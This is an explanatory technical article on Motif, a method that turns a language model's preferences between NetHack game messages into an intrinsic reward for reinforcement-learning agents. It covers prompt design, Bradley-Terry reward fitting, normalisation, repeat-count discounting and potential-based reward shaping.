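# Turning a language model's preferences over events into a reward for training agents, and the risks of AI-generated feedback

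## Why an agent might learn from a language model's preferences

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback is a family of methods that train one AI system on the judgements of another. In one version, a language model reads two short texts, each describing something that has just happened in an environment such as a video game, and picks the better event. Engineers collect many of these choices, fit a small scoring function to them, and use the scores to train an agent that acts in the environment. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) introduced a system of the same name that does this in the dungeon game NetHack. A language model has already learned a good deal about keys, doors and monsters, so the agent doesn't have to discover it all by trial and error. But the agent may also pick up the language model's mistakes, and training may magnify them.

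### Rewards that come too late

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the environment gives the agent an observation, such as a game screen or a camera image. The agent picks an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy takes the observations so far and returns a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected sum of γᵗrₜ over all steps t, where rₜ is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, so later rewards count for less.

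An agent learns by trying actions without being shown the right ones, and the learning algorithm makes an action more likely when more reward than usual followed it. The agent therefore needs to find some reward before it can learn from it. Suppose the environment gives a reward only at a goal twenty moves away, the agent has four possible moves at each step, and exactly one sequence reaches the goal. An agent that moves at random will find that sequence about once in a trillion attempts. Every other attempt returns zero, whether the agent nearly reached the goal or walked in circles. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) notes that reinforcement learning works well when random sequences of actions find rewards easily, but tends to fail when rewards are sparse. Even after a success, the algorithm still has to work out which of the preceding steps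 led to the reward, which researchers call the credit assignment problem.

Klissarov and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to open a locked door. A person who came across a key would take it, knowing that it might help. The agent starts without that knowledge, so it has to pick up the key, carry it to the door and use it there by accident, often enough for the algorithm to learn the connection.

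One fix is to write the missing knowledge into the reward by hand, with a small bonus for picking up the key and another for reaching the door. Klissarov and colleagues reject this because it takes new work for every task. It is also easy to get wrong. An agent that earns a point for each key it picks up may learn to drop the same key and pick it up again repeatedly.

### Paying for novelty

An older and more general fix is to reward the agent for exploring. The environment provides the task reward (papers usually call it extrinsic), the designer adds an intrinsic reward to guide learning, and the agent trains on the sum of the two. In the simplest scheme, the intrinsic reward depends on how often the agent has visited a state. If the bonus is 1/√n, where n is the number of visits, the agent receives 1 on the first visit and 1/2 on the fourth. Counting visits fails in rich environments because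 the agent almost never sees exactly the same screen twice.

Random Network Distillation, the method of Burda and colleagues, estimates novelty without counting. It uses two neural networks, a target and a predictor. The target has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation into an arbitrary list of numbers. The predictor is trained to reproduce the target's output on the observations the agent has met. Its squared error is therefore larger on unfamiliar observations, and this error is the agent's bonus. Some earlier bonuses rewarded the agent for errors in predicting the next observation, so an agent could collect reward forever by sitting in front of a television showing static. The target network avoids this problem because it is a fixed function, so its output for a given observation is never random.

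Burda and colleagues tested this on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose rewards lie hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. An agent trained on the bonus alone, with no task reward, consistently found more than half of the game's rooms. With both rewards, their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. It is less clear how much this particular bonus contributed. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) reran several methods on the same game with the same underlying agent, and an older bonus based on approximate counts matched the newer ones. That comparison left out some of the techniques that Burda and colleagues had combined with their bonus, so it doesn't prove that their bonus is no better than the older one.

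Novelty gives an agent little guidance, whichever bonus is used. The bonus rewards the agent for seeing a key for the first time, but also for seeing an unusual stretch of wall. As the key becomes familiar, the bonus shrinks, whether or not the agent has learned what keys are for. The agent must still learn from experience what a person would know before starting.

### Borrowing someone else's judgement

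People can supply this kind of knowledge even when they can't write it down as a formula or perform the task themselves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed the better behaviour. A typical answer took three to five seconds. The researchers then trained a reward model, which scores behaviour, to give higher scores to the clips people chose. They used the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of being chosen. The agent trained on those scores while contractors compared new clips of its behaviour. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which had no obvious reward formula. *Aligning Large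 Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) still presents this as the standard sequence for language models, with preference data first, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning. Among the variants, *SP3O* (2026) skips the reward model, and *PAWS* (2026) uses short segments because people struggle to compare long stretches of behaviour reliably.

Human labels cost money, and training a language model takes tens of thousands of them, so researchers began using models to compare replies instead. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, asked a language model which of two replies to a harmful request better satisfied a written principle from a list of about ten. They mixed these AI labels for harmlessness with human labels for helpfulness and trained one preference model on both. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*,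 had an off-the-shelf model label all the pairs, at an estimated cost of less than a tenth of human annotation, and reported results as good as or better than those from human labels on three text tasks. They also observed that training a reward model on a language model's labels is a form of distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the judgements of a large one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, describes the substitution as replacing the probability that a person prefers the first answer with the probability that a model does. It then matters how closely the two probabilities agree and how the difference affects training. Bai and colleagues warned that using AI feedback further automates decision making and may well obscure it.

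Motif uses this method for a somewhat different purpose. When a chatbot trains on AI labels, the labels stand in for its users' opinions, and researchers can check them against those opinions. A dungeon game has an outside measure of success, which is whether the agent makes progress. The language model's preferences guide the agent along the way, in place of a novelty bonus.

### NetHack as the testing ground

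NetHack is a 1987 game that draws its dungeons in text characters. The player must descend more than fifty levels to fetch the Amulet of Yendor, then escape with it through five very hard final levels. In *The NetHack Learning Environment*, Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) built a research interface around the game without changing its rules. The game generates a new dungeon for each play, so an agent can't memorise a route, and it hides whatever is out of the hero's sight. The agent has 93 possible actions, including kicking, eating and praying. Expert wins usually take tens of thousands of turns, and an average winning game can run to hundreds of thousands. *Dungeons and Data* (2022) puts a NetHack episode at ten to a hundred times the length of one in the strategy game StarCraft II. *MiniHack the Planet* (2021) judged the full game to be beyond the reinforcement learning of its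 day. Three years later, *BALROG* (2024) still described agents that learn from scratch as struggling with it, partly because rewards are sparse and it is hard to work out which actions earned them.

Küttler and colleagues doubted that novelty bonuses would help much in NetHack, where an agent constantly finds itself somewhere new. Their results mostly supported this. Agents with only the Random Network Distillation bonus made no significant progress through the dungeon, even when the researchers fixed the random seed so that the dungeon stayed the same from game to game. Changing layouts therefore can't fully explain the failure. When added to a task reward, the bonus sometimes helped, raising one character's success at finding the first staircase from 77% to 91%, but it lowered another's from 80% to 67%.

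The feature of NetHack that matters most for Motif is its text messages. Klissarov and colleagues report that the game displays a message on about 10 to 20% of screens, usually to describe something that has just happened, such as "The door opens.", "You kill the newt!", or, after the hero walks into a wall, "It's solid stone." These messages caption events in words that a language model can read without seeing the map. Few environments provide such captions. To use the same method with a kitchen robot, someone would first have to build a system to caption its camera images.

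Klissarov and colleagues used three kinds of task from the NetHack Learning Environment. In the score task, the agent's reward at each step is the increase in the game's own score, which early on comes mainly from killing monsters and descending levels. Reward is fairly frequent, so this is the easiest task to learn from. The score is an imperfect measure of good play, because experts can win NetHack while deliberately keeping it low. The staircase tasks give a reward once, when the agent first enters the second, third or fourth level, depending on the version. The oracle task gives a reward only when the agent finds the Oracle, a character located between levels five and nine. In the original 2020 experiments by Küttler and colleagues, agents trained for a billion steps and none learned to find her, though one valkyrie reached her once by luck. Motif's versions of the staircase and oracle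 tasks give a reward of 50 for success, while Küttler and colleagues gave 100 for the staircase and 1,000 for the Oracle, so the raw reward totals in the two papers can't be compared directly.

### Three stages and one assumption

Motif's pipeline has three stages. First, a language model reads pairs of captions from recorded games and labels the first as better, the second as better, or neither. The recordings need to contain only observations, not the player's actions or rewards. Second, a small network trains on these labels until its scores for captions match the language model's choices as closely as possible. This distillation step is necessary because the agent's training software runs through about 20,000 game frames a second, far too many to consult a 70-billion-parameter language model about each one. Third, the agent learns to play NetHack by ordinary reinforcement learning, with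 the small network's score as an intrinsic reward and no further use of the language model. The researchers can use the intrinsic reward alone or add it to the task reward, with a weight on each.

This approach relies on the idea that "it is often easier to evaluate than to generate", as Klissarov and colleagues put it. Mila's *Motif*, a plain-language account from the Quebec institute where several of the researchers worked, explains how this applies to NetHack. A language model would need a full description of the map in words, an understanding of the game's many actions, and the ability to keep a plan going for thousands of turns to play the game, but it can judge a pair of captions with roughly the knowledge that an open door is more promising than a solid wall. Similarly, the people in the 2017 experiments could recognise a good backflip without being able to steer a robot through one.

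There is little direct evidence for the assumption in NetHack. Klissarov and colleagues tried having a language model choose the actions, and the agent made no progress, but they conceded that much more work on the prompts might have changed the result. Even if the assumption holds, judging is easy partly because the annotator gets a narrower question. It can recognize that descending a staircase is generally a good sign in NetHack, but it can't tell from the caption alone whether the hero is currently far too weak for the level below.

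## Asking a language model to compare events

Motif's language model labels a fixed set of half a million pairs of NetHack messages, without observing gameplay. Its knowledge influences the agent only through those labels, so the choice of messages and the wording of the question put to the model both matter a good deal.

### Where the messages come from

Klissarov and colleagues collected the messages by recording games played by a different agent, a standard NetHack agent called Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5. Despite its name, this is an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent. They trained it for a billion steps to raise the game's score and saved 100 games after every 100 million steps. They did 10 of these training runs, each with a different random seed, which gave them roughly 10,000 games and about 10 million observations.

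Klissarov and colleagues saved games throughout the recording agent's training, so the recordings mix clumsy play with fairly competent play. The recordings only need to cover enough of what can happen in the game, even if the agent plays badly. The message "You find a hidden passage." is useful even if the hero died three turns later. However, the method uses the game's score to train the recording agent, which would be a problem in a game where rewards are rare.

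They drew 500,000 pairs from these observations and used the same pairs in all their experiments, replacing only the labels to test another prompt or a smaller language model. A difference between two agents therefore can't come from one annotator having had easier pairs.

How Klissarov and colleagues drew the pairs is less clear. Only 10 to 20% of screens have messages, so two screens drawn at random would both be blank between 64% and 81% of the time. Yet they report that the two messages were identical in only about 5 to 10% of pairs, including pairs of blanks. This means at most about a third of the sampled screens can have been blank (the square root of 0.10 is 0.32), so screens with messages must have been overrepresented. They describe the messages as drawn at random and mention no filter in the paper, and the instructions published with their code start from pairs already drawn. Perhaps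 they removed most blank screens beforehand.

With plain random sampling, only 95,000 to 180,000 of the 500,000 pairs would have contained any message. Anyone repeating the method in another game has to decide how to handle long stretches without messages.

### What the prompt asks

The annotator was the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta. Klissarov and colleagues did not train it further on NetHack, so they first tested its existing knowledge by asking about the game. Llama 2 gave a full description that included the Amulet of Yendor. FLAN-T5 XXL, another language model, wrongly described NetHack as a first-person shooter, but it could still have returned a label for every pair.

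The instructions began by casting Llama 2 as a "helpful and honest judge of good gameplaying and progress". Klissarov and colleagues found that this wording kept the model focused on the messages it was given, whereas some other prompts led it to invent interactions. The main prompt then asked Llama 2 to write down what it knew about NetHack and state the goal of the game. Next, it had to explain what each message meant, using only the message and its knowledge of the game, and compare the two. It then answered 1, 2 or None.

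Asking for the reasoning before the answer is called chain-of-thought prompting. A language model writes one word at a time, and each new word depends on the text so far. Llama 2's answer therefore depended on the summary of the game and the interpretation of both messages that it had already written.

The default prompt also included a one-sentence hint to prefer agents that maximise the score, "for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs". The labels in the main experiments therefore reflect both what Llama 2 learned in training and a person's rough description of good play. Klissarov and colleagues also wrote a "zero-knowledge" version without the hint, and three versions with instructions to favour gold, descent or combat instead. Each version needed a new round of labelling. Another version reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, and in one task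 this changed what the agent learned to do.

In one published answer, Llama 2 compared the messages "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm." and "It's solid stone." It chose the first, with the explanation that a staircase offers a way deeper into the dungeon and a helmet might help in combat. The choice is sensible, but the explanation is partly wrong because this staircase leads up.

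A short program then searched the model's text for the answer. If it found none, it asked in the same conversation which description was best and listed the three permitted replies. If that failed too, Klissarov and colleagues dropped the pair. They report an overall response rate of around 90% for most prompts, which would mean losing about 50,000 pairs out of half a million. The dropped pairs may not be a random sample, since odd or confusing messages seem more likely to keep the model from giving a usable answer. When the two messages were identical, the program recorded a tie without querying the model.

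Klissarov and colleagues estimate that labelling 100,000 pairs on NVIDIA V100 GPUs takes 72 GPU hours with the 70-billion-parameter model and 32 with the 7-billion-parameter version. At that rate, the larger model would need about 360 GPU hours to label the full dataset, or roughly two days on a machine with eight GPUs. That is a modest amount of computation if the labelling is done only once. But at about 2.6 seconds of GPU time per comparison, making one comparison for each step of a two-billion-step training run would keep a single GPU busy for about 160 years.

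### Why "neither" is allowed

An annotator that must always choose between two messages will sometimes choose arbitrarily. If it had to compare a blank message with "It's solid stone.", it might favour whichever came first or was longer, and the reward model would then learn this arbitrary preference as if it reflected something about NetHack. Klissarov and colleagues let the annotator answer "neither" to reduce this noise, and they say that this also helps to normalise the rewards. During training, Motif treats "neither" as a tie and draws the two scores together, so unimportant messages tend to end up with similar scores.

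"Neither" can mean that two events are equally good or that the annotator can't tell which is better. Llama 2 might answer None for two messages about obscure items because it lacks information about what the items do, and Motif would still learn equal rewards for them. The reworded prompt explicitly offers None as the answer "under high uncertainty", so it uses the same label for uncertainty and equality.

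The annotator also has little context for its judgments. A NetHack observation includes the map and the hero's position and health, but the prompt contains only the two messages. It omits the action that led to each message and what happened on the previous turn. Motif's finished reward model scored "There is a sewer rat corpse here; eat it?" among the highest of all messages. A fresh rat is a decent meal for a hungry hero, but an old one can be deadly, and the message is the same in both cases. Likewise, "You see here a runed dagger." can appear each time the hero steps onto the dagger's square, and the annotator can't distinguish the tenth sighting from the first.

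So Motif's labels apply to kinds of events, regardless of the circumstances. This may be enough for the early part of NetHack, since opening a door is usually a good sign no matter who opens it or when.

### How many pairs Motif needs

Klissarov and colleagues also tested how much of the dataset they could remove. They removed pairs in two ways, both based on the final score of the game each observation came from. To make the data less varied, they dropped every pair with an observation from the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring 5% of the distribution, then repeated this with 15%, 25% and 35%. To remove the better play, they dropped every pair with an observation from a game that scored above 1,300, then repeated this with limits of 1,000, 700 and 400. After each cut they trained a new reward model and used it, together with the task reward, to train new agents.

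Trimming 25% from each end, or capping the score at 700, left about 100,000 pairs and barely reduced the agents' performance. Trimming 35%, or capping the score at 400, left only a few tens of thousands of pairs, and performance collapsed.

These cuts reduce both the number of pairs and the range of play, so they don't show that Motif needs about 100,000 labels. A pair survives only if both of its observations do. If the two observations are drawn independently, trimming 25% from each end keeps half of the observations but only a quarter of the pairs, or 125,000. Trimming 35% keeps 30% of the observations and 9% of the pairs, or 45,000. The dataset that failed was therefore both small and narrow, and either could have caused the failure. Drawing 45,000 pairs at random from the full range of games would have shown whether the small size alone was enough to cause it.

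In the notes to their code, Klissarov and colleagues say that 100,000 pairs "should be able to roughly reproduce" most of their results. This is a rough guide for other researchers, but it is consistent with the tests. The successful run with a cap of 700 also suggests that recordings of mediocre play are sufficient if there are enough of them.

### When messages are too thin

Messages alone were not enough when researchers wanted more specific behaviour. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) divided NetHack play into five skills and used Motif's method to build a separate reward for each. The Discoverer explores the current dungeon level without leaving it. The Descender looks for stairs down, and the Ascender looks for stairs up. The Merchant trades with shopkeepers, and the Worshipper uses altars to check whether items are cursed.

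Their initial experiments showed that messages didn't provide enough context for rewards this specific. Motif's original reward could be vague, because opening doors and killing newts help with almost anything a player might want to do. But the Ascender's prompt counts only a successful climb to a higher level as progress, and a message like "You find a hidden door." doesn't help in judging whether the player has made one. The Discoverer has to avoid changing levels, and a message about killing a monster doesn't show which level the monster was on.

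Klissarov and colleagues therefore also gave the annotator the hero's dungeon level and experience level, along with the difference between the current state and the state 100 steps earlier. The difference shows whether the hero has, for example, gone from level three to level two. Sending all 100 states would have made the prompt far too long, and most of the text would have been repeated.

They also switched the annotator to the newer Llama 3.1, again with 70 billion parameters, and added human games from the *Dungeons and Data* collection to the recordings. The response rate rose to around 98%, but the better language model may be the reason. The prompt now reserved "None" for pairs in which both descriptions contained undesirable events. The formula for training the reward model has no term for ties, so those labels have no effect on training.

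The extra context was easy to add because NetHack displays these statistics as numbers on every screen. Someone still had to decide which ones mattered, and a different set of skills might call for others, such as the hero's health, which wasn't included.

### Comparing images

In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) raise two objections to using text in robotics, where no game supplies the captions. Some states, such as the shape of a half-folded cloth, are hard to put into words. Also, a program that writes descriptions usually uses the exact positions of objects, which are available in a simulator but may not be available to a real robot.

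Wang and colleagues instead use a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, as the annotator. They give it two camera images and a sentence stating the goal, and the model first writes a comparison of how well each image achieves that goal. A second prompt contains the comparison and asks for a label of 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, or -1 if there is no discernible difference. This is close to Motif's prompt, except that it takes two queries. They use the same template for all seven of their simulated tasks, which range from balancing a pole to folding a cloth, and change only the goal. They also considered asking for a score for each image, but regard such scores as noisy and inconsistent.

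Wang and colleagues ask a narrower question than the one used in Motif. They ask which image is closer to a stated goal and use the answers as the task reward, whereas Motif's intrinsic reward comes from judgments about which event is a better sign in an open-ended game. Wang and colleagues also discard every pair labelled -1, so they never treat uncertainty as a tie.

Wang and colleagues assume that a person could judge success from one image or a sequence of images, but in their experiments each item is a single image. Like a NetHack message, a single image leaves out what happened just before. An image of a nearly upright pole, for example, doesn't show whether the pole is coming to rest or falling over.

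### Comparing videos

Ni, Lu and Cai (2026), in *CoRe*, replace the images with short videos. They argue that natural language, coordinates and single images may not express a preference adequately, and cite Motif as an example of using natural language. Video, in their view, carries more information and shows how a task unfolds. Their annotator, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, receives a task description, images of the start and the goal, and two clips. It can label the clips incomparable, which excludes the pair from the reward model's training. It also estimates how important each frame is.

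To check the labels, Ni and colleagues counted how often the annotator favoured the option with higher task completion. These are the averages over their ten robot tasks:

| What the annotator compared | Correct | Incorrect | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two images | 41.6% | 15.6% | 42.8% |
| Two videos | 51.5% | 15.0% | 33.5% |

The annotator did better with videos than with images, mainly because it abstained less often. The share of wrong labels hardly changed. When it gave a preference, it was right about 73% of the time with images and 77% with videos. Even with videos, it abstained on a third of the pairs and got nearly a quarter of the rest wrong, so it is still a fairly poor judge of whether a robot is making progress.

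Video also allowed Ni and colleagues to use fewer labels, but each label covers more images. For folding a cloth, they used 150 labels and about 1,200 images, while the image-based method of Wang and colleagues used 500 labels and 1,000 images. On the seven tasks with rigid or jointed objects, they used both fewer labels and fewer images, with 4,000 images against 10,000.

The accuracy check compares only images and videos, so none of this tests video against text. The nearest evidence comes from another part of *CoRe*. The full system adds two rewards, one learned from the video preferences and one that a language model writes as computer code, using quantities such as an object's position. Ni and colleagues also trained agents on each reward separately. Agents trained on the code alone pressed a button successfully 59% of the time and inserted a peg 88% of the time, compared with 9% and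 36% for the video-based reward alone. The video-based reward did better on all three tasks with cloth, rope or water. Code isn't the same as a caption, but these results fit the complaint about cloth. They also suggest that a symbolic description can work very well when a few numbers capture what matters.

Captions also help by leaving out irrelevant detail. NetHack's designers chose decades ago which events deserved a message, so Motif's annotator receives text about doors and monsters without the rest of the screen. A camera records everything in view, so when Ni and colleagues trained their image-based reward models, they made the robot arm transparent and adjusted the camera to show only the objects relevant to the task.

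## Turning comparisons into a reward paid at every step

Each of Motif's labels records a comparison between two messages, but the agent needs a number for each message it receives. In principle, Llama 2 could supply that number during play by comparing each new message with a fixed reference message, but this is impractical because each comparison takes about 2.6 seconds of GPU time. Keeping up with an agent that trains on 20,000 frames a second would require roughly 52,000 GPUs.

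Klissarov and colleagues instead train a small network on the labels. It takes one message, character by character, and returns a single number as the message's score. The network is convolutional, meaning it slides small pattern detectors along the text, so it can respond to a fragment such as "You kill the" wherever the fragment appears. A table of stored labels would be faster still, but *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) notes that it would have no entry for a message the language model never labelled. The network can give "You kill the gecko!" a sensible score even if its training pairs mentioned only newts and jackals.

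### From choices to scores

The network learns from the labels through the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two messages, the formula gives the probability that the annotator prefers A:

P(A ≻ B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) turns this into 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), which depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88%, and 3 gives 95%.

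Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a judge perceives the value of each option with some random error and picks whichever seems higher. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right, the Bradley-Terry formula follows exactly. This assumption fits a person wavering between two close options better than it fits Llama 2, because Klissarov and colleagues ran Llama 2 at a low sampling temperature, which makes a language model give much the same answer each time. For Motif, the formula is mainly a convenient way to fit one scale to many choices that don't quite agree.

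Training adjusts the network to make the actual labels as probable as possible. For each pair, Motif computes a loss, which is larger when the label is more surprising:

- If the label is "first", the loss is −ln P(1 ≻ 2).
- If the label is "second", the loss is −ln P(2 ≻ 1).
- If the label is "neither", the loss is −½ ln P(1 ≻ 2) − ½ ln P(2 ≻ 1).

The loss on a pair is only 0.01 if the network gives the chosen message a probability of 99%, but 4.6 if the probability is 1%. For a tie, the loss is smallest when the network predicts 50%, where it is 0.69, and it rises to 1.20 at 90%, so training on ties moves the two scores closer together.

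Suppose the annotator compares messages A and B ten times, preferring A seven times and B once, and answering "neither" twice. Each tie counts as half a win for each message, making the result 8 to 2. If p is the predicted probability that A wins, the total loss is −8 ln p − 2 ln(1 − p). The loss is smallest when 8/p = 2/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.8 and a gap between the scores of ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. Discarding the ties, as Wang and colleagues do with their images, would leave 7 to 1 and a wider gap of ln 7, or about 1.95.

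If A had won all ten comparisons, no gap between the scores would be large enough, because widening it would always bring the predicted probability closer to 100% and reduce the loss a little more. *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2024), which fits the same kind of scores to a language model's rankings, makes this point about an annotator that never contradicts itself. In practice, the gap stops growing when training ends. Klissarov and colleagues made ten passes through their data, by which time the loss on a held-out fifth of the pairs had levelled off.

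The size of a gap therefore reflects how consistently the annotator preferred one message, not how much better the event is. Llama 2 might always prefer killing a newt to bumping into a wall, and always prefer finding the Amulet of Yendor to killing a newt. The two gaps could then be about equal, even though newts are among the weakest monsters in the game and the Amulet is the object of the quest.

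The network also has to fit all the pairs at once, and the formula makes the gaps between scores add up. If A beats B by four to one and B beats C by four to one, the formula predicts that A will beat C by sixteen to one. Sometimes an annotator's choices are circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. No set of scores can reproduce that, and the best fit gives all three messages the same score.

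### A zero that the labels don't fix

The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change its predictions. Zeng and colleagues state more generally that preference data have no single best-fitting reward function unless someone fixes the value of one reference option in advance. The gaps do have a unit, since a gap of ln 4 always means odds of four to one. But this unit measures the annotator's consistency, and the labels provide no way to convert it into game points.

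Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't affect a comparison between two messages, but it matters a lot to an agent that adds up rewards over thousands of steps. If the constant is 0.1, surviving for another 1,000 steps earns an extra 100 before discounting, so the agent might do well by hiding in a corner. Subtracting 0.1 at every step has the opposite effect, favoring a quick death because it ends the losses.

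Lin and colleagues showed how sensitive an agent can be to this choice in a small grid world, where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. They rewarded the agent with the score of each state minus a fixed penalty per step. With many of the penalty sizes they tried, the agent failed to learn the task. The scores came from a model trained on correct rankings, so annotator mistakes can't explain the failures.

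### Normalising, cutting and counting

Motif sets the zero point by convention. Klissarov and colleagues subtract the mean score and divide by the standard deviation, so the average message scores 0 and a typical message scores about one unit above or below it. This keeps the rewards in a similar range when the prompt or annotator changes. However, the zero depends on the recordings. If they had come from better players, the average message would probably have described a better event, and killing a newt would have earned less.

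Klissarov and colleagues then set the reward to zero for every message that scores below the median and leave the other scores unchanged. They do this to reduce the noise from training on an imperfect annotator's labels, and they accept that it also discards some useful information. The lowest-scoring messages include some that are useless as guidance, such as "Unknown command 'M'." and "Core dumped." But they also include "You kick the kitten." and "You collapse under your load.", which describe things a player should avoid. After the cut, the agent gets the same reward for kicking the kitten as for crossing an empty room.

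Motif therefore gives rewards for good events and almost no penalties for bad ones. Negative rewards can remain only for messages that score between the median and the mean, when the median is lower. The agent can still learn to avoid danger, but only because danger reduces its later rewards. For example, a dead hero can't earn rewards for opening more doors. Kicking the kitten lowers the agent's total reward only if losing a helpful pet reduces its rewards later in the game.

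In the last step, Motif divides the score by N³, where N is the number of times the same message has appeared in the current game, including this time. The first appearance earns the full score, the second earns an eighth of it, and the third earns a twenty-seventh. The sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … converges to about 1.202, so an agent that keeps triggering the same message collects at most about 1.2 times the first reward, and it has most of that after two appearances.

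The exponent matters a great deal here. The table gives the total payment for one repeated message as a multiple of its first payment.

| Exponent | After 10 appearances | After 1,000 appearances | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no count) | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 1 | 2.93 | 7.49 | none |
| 2 | 1.55 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 3 (Motif) | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

Klissarov and colleagues varied the exponent and the cut on the score task. Most settings worked about equally well, but the method failed with an exponent of zero, which removes the count. Llama 2's labels encouraged the agent to interact with armour and weapons, which is standard strategy in NetHack, and the reward model reproduced those labels. The score task's set of actions doesn't allow these interactions, so without the count the agent got stuck in endless loops attempting them.

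The count has drawbacks because it compares exact text. "$ - 3 gold pieces." and "$ - 4 gold pieces." are different messages, so each earns the full reward the first time it appears. "You descend the stairs." has the same wording on every level, so the tenth descent earns a thousandth of the reward for the first, even though the game's main goal lies more than fifty levels down. Motif therefore mainly rewards the first time each kind of good event happens in a game. The reduction for repeated events comes from the researchers, not from Llama 2's preferences.

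Klissarov and colleagues tested whether Motif's performance comes mostly from the count rather than the language model. They gave every message a value of 1, which leaves little more than a bonus for messages that are new in the current game. This version wasn't competitive with Motif, and neither were two other novelty bonuses they tried. Motif seems to need both the count and the language model's scores, since it fails when either is removed.

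Counting exact repeats is easy with NetHack's fixed messages and much harder with camera images, which almost never repeat. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) tried discouraging repetition through the prompt instead. They gave the annotator pairs of short sequences rather than single observations and asked it to avoid sequences with repetition. In NetHack, this worked about as well as the count, but only with two additions that made training more complicated: the reward model also had to take earlier observations into account, and the researchers had to collect new labels as the agent trained. Without either of these, performance collapsed.

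### Adding the task reward

When the environment has a task reward, Motif adds the two together:

total reward = α₁ × intrinsic reward + α₂ × task reward

Klissarov and colleagues set α₁ to 0.1 throughout. They set α₂ to 0.1 for the score task and to 10 for the staircase and oracle tasks, where the reward for success is 50, or 500 after weighting. The weighted reward for a new message that scores two standard deviations above the average is 0.2, so one success is worth 2,500 such messages before discounting. But the task reward stays at zero until the agent first succeeds, so until then the agent learns only from the intrinsic reward.

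On the score task, they also varied α₂, the weight on the game's score. The agents did best when the two weights were about equal. As α₂ increased further, their scores tended to fall until they matched those of agents trained on the score alone. If the agents always found the best policy for their reward, putting more weight on the score could only raise their scores or leave them unchanged. In practice, they stop far short of the best policy. The intrinsic reward appears to help by making good behaviour easier to learn, even though it isn't what the researchers measure.

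### A bonus that can change the best policy

An added reward can make learning easier and still lead the agent to the wrong destination. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one family of bonuses avoids this problem. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give its form:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here, s is the state before an action, s′ is the state after it, γ is the discount factor, and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Researchers call Φ a potential and the method potential-based shaping. The agent gains reward for moving to a state with a higher potential and loses reward for moving to one with a lower potential.

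The proof relies on terms that cancel. Suppose a game passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The first bonus is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, after one step of discounting, is γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). When we add the bonuses, the two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and the same thing happens at every later step. If the game never ends, or if its final state has a potential of zero, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀). That total depends only on where the agent starts, so it changes the value of every policy by the same amount and doesn't affect which policy is best.

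Consider again the agent that earns a point for each key it picks up and learns to drop the key and pick it up repeatedly. Let the potential be 1 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. Picking up the key gives a reward of 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99. Dropping it on the next step gives 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is worth −0.99 after discounting, so the two rewards cancel and the agent gains nothing from the loop.

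The slides describe this form as sufficient and necessary. It is necessary because any other bonus based on states and actions will change the best policy for some environment and task reward. A different bonus may still be harmless in a particular game, but there is no general guarantee. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by identifying every change to a reward that preserves the best policies.

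Motif's reward is not potential-based. The agent receives a message's score when the message appears, and no later step subtracts it. The reward also depends on how often the message has already appeared in the game, whereas a potential in the 1999 theorem depends only on the current state. Potential-based bonuses cancel when the agent returns to the state where it started, but Motif's add up to a positive total, which the adjustment for repeated messages keeps small.

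Such a bonus can change the agent's best route. Suppose reaching a goal gives a reward of 50, and the discount factor is 0.99. A 10-step route is worth 50 × 0.99¹⁰, or 45.22, and a 20-step route is worth 40.90. Now add a bonus of 2 for each of three new messages that appear on the longer route at steps 3, 6 and 9. After discounting, the bonuses add 5.65, which raises the longer route's value to 46.55 and makes it the better choice. A potential-based bonus couldn't do this, because both routes start and end in the same states.

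Motif's weights limit this particular problem in the staircase and oracle tasks, where reaching the goal gives a reward of 500 and a few doors add less than 1. They limit it less in the score task, where both weights are 0.1.

Klissarov and colleagues also could not have solved the problem by using the difference between successive scores as the reward. Their scores apply to messages, and a message usually describes an event that is over by the next screen. Suppose "The door opens." scores 2 and the next screen, which has no message, scores 0. The agent would gain almost 2 when the door opened and lose 2 one step later, for a discounted total of zero. To use potential-based shaping, Motif would need to score the situation, including that the door is now open, but its reward model receives only the message.

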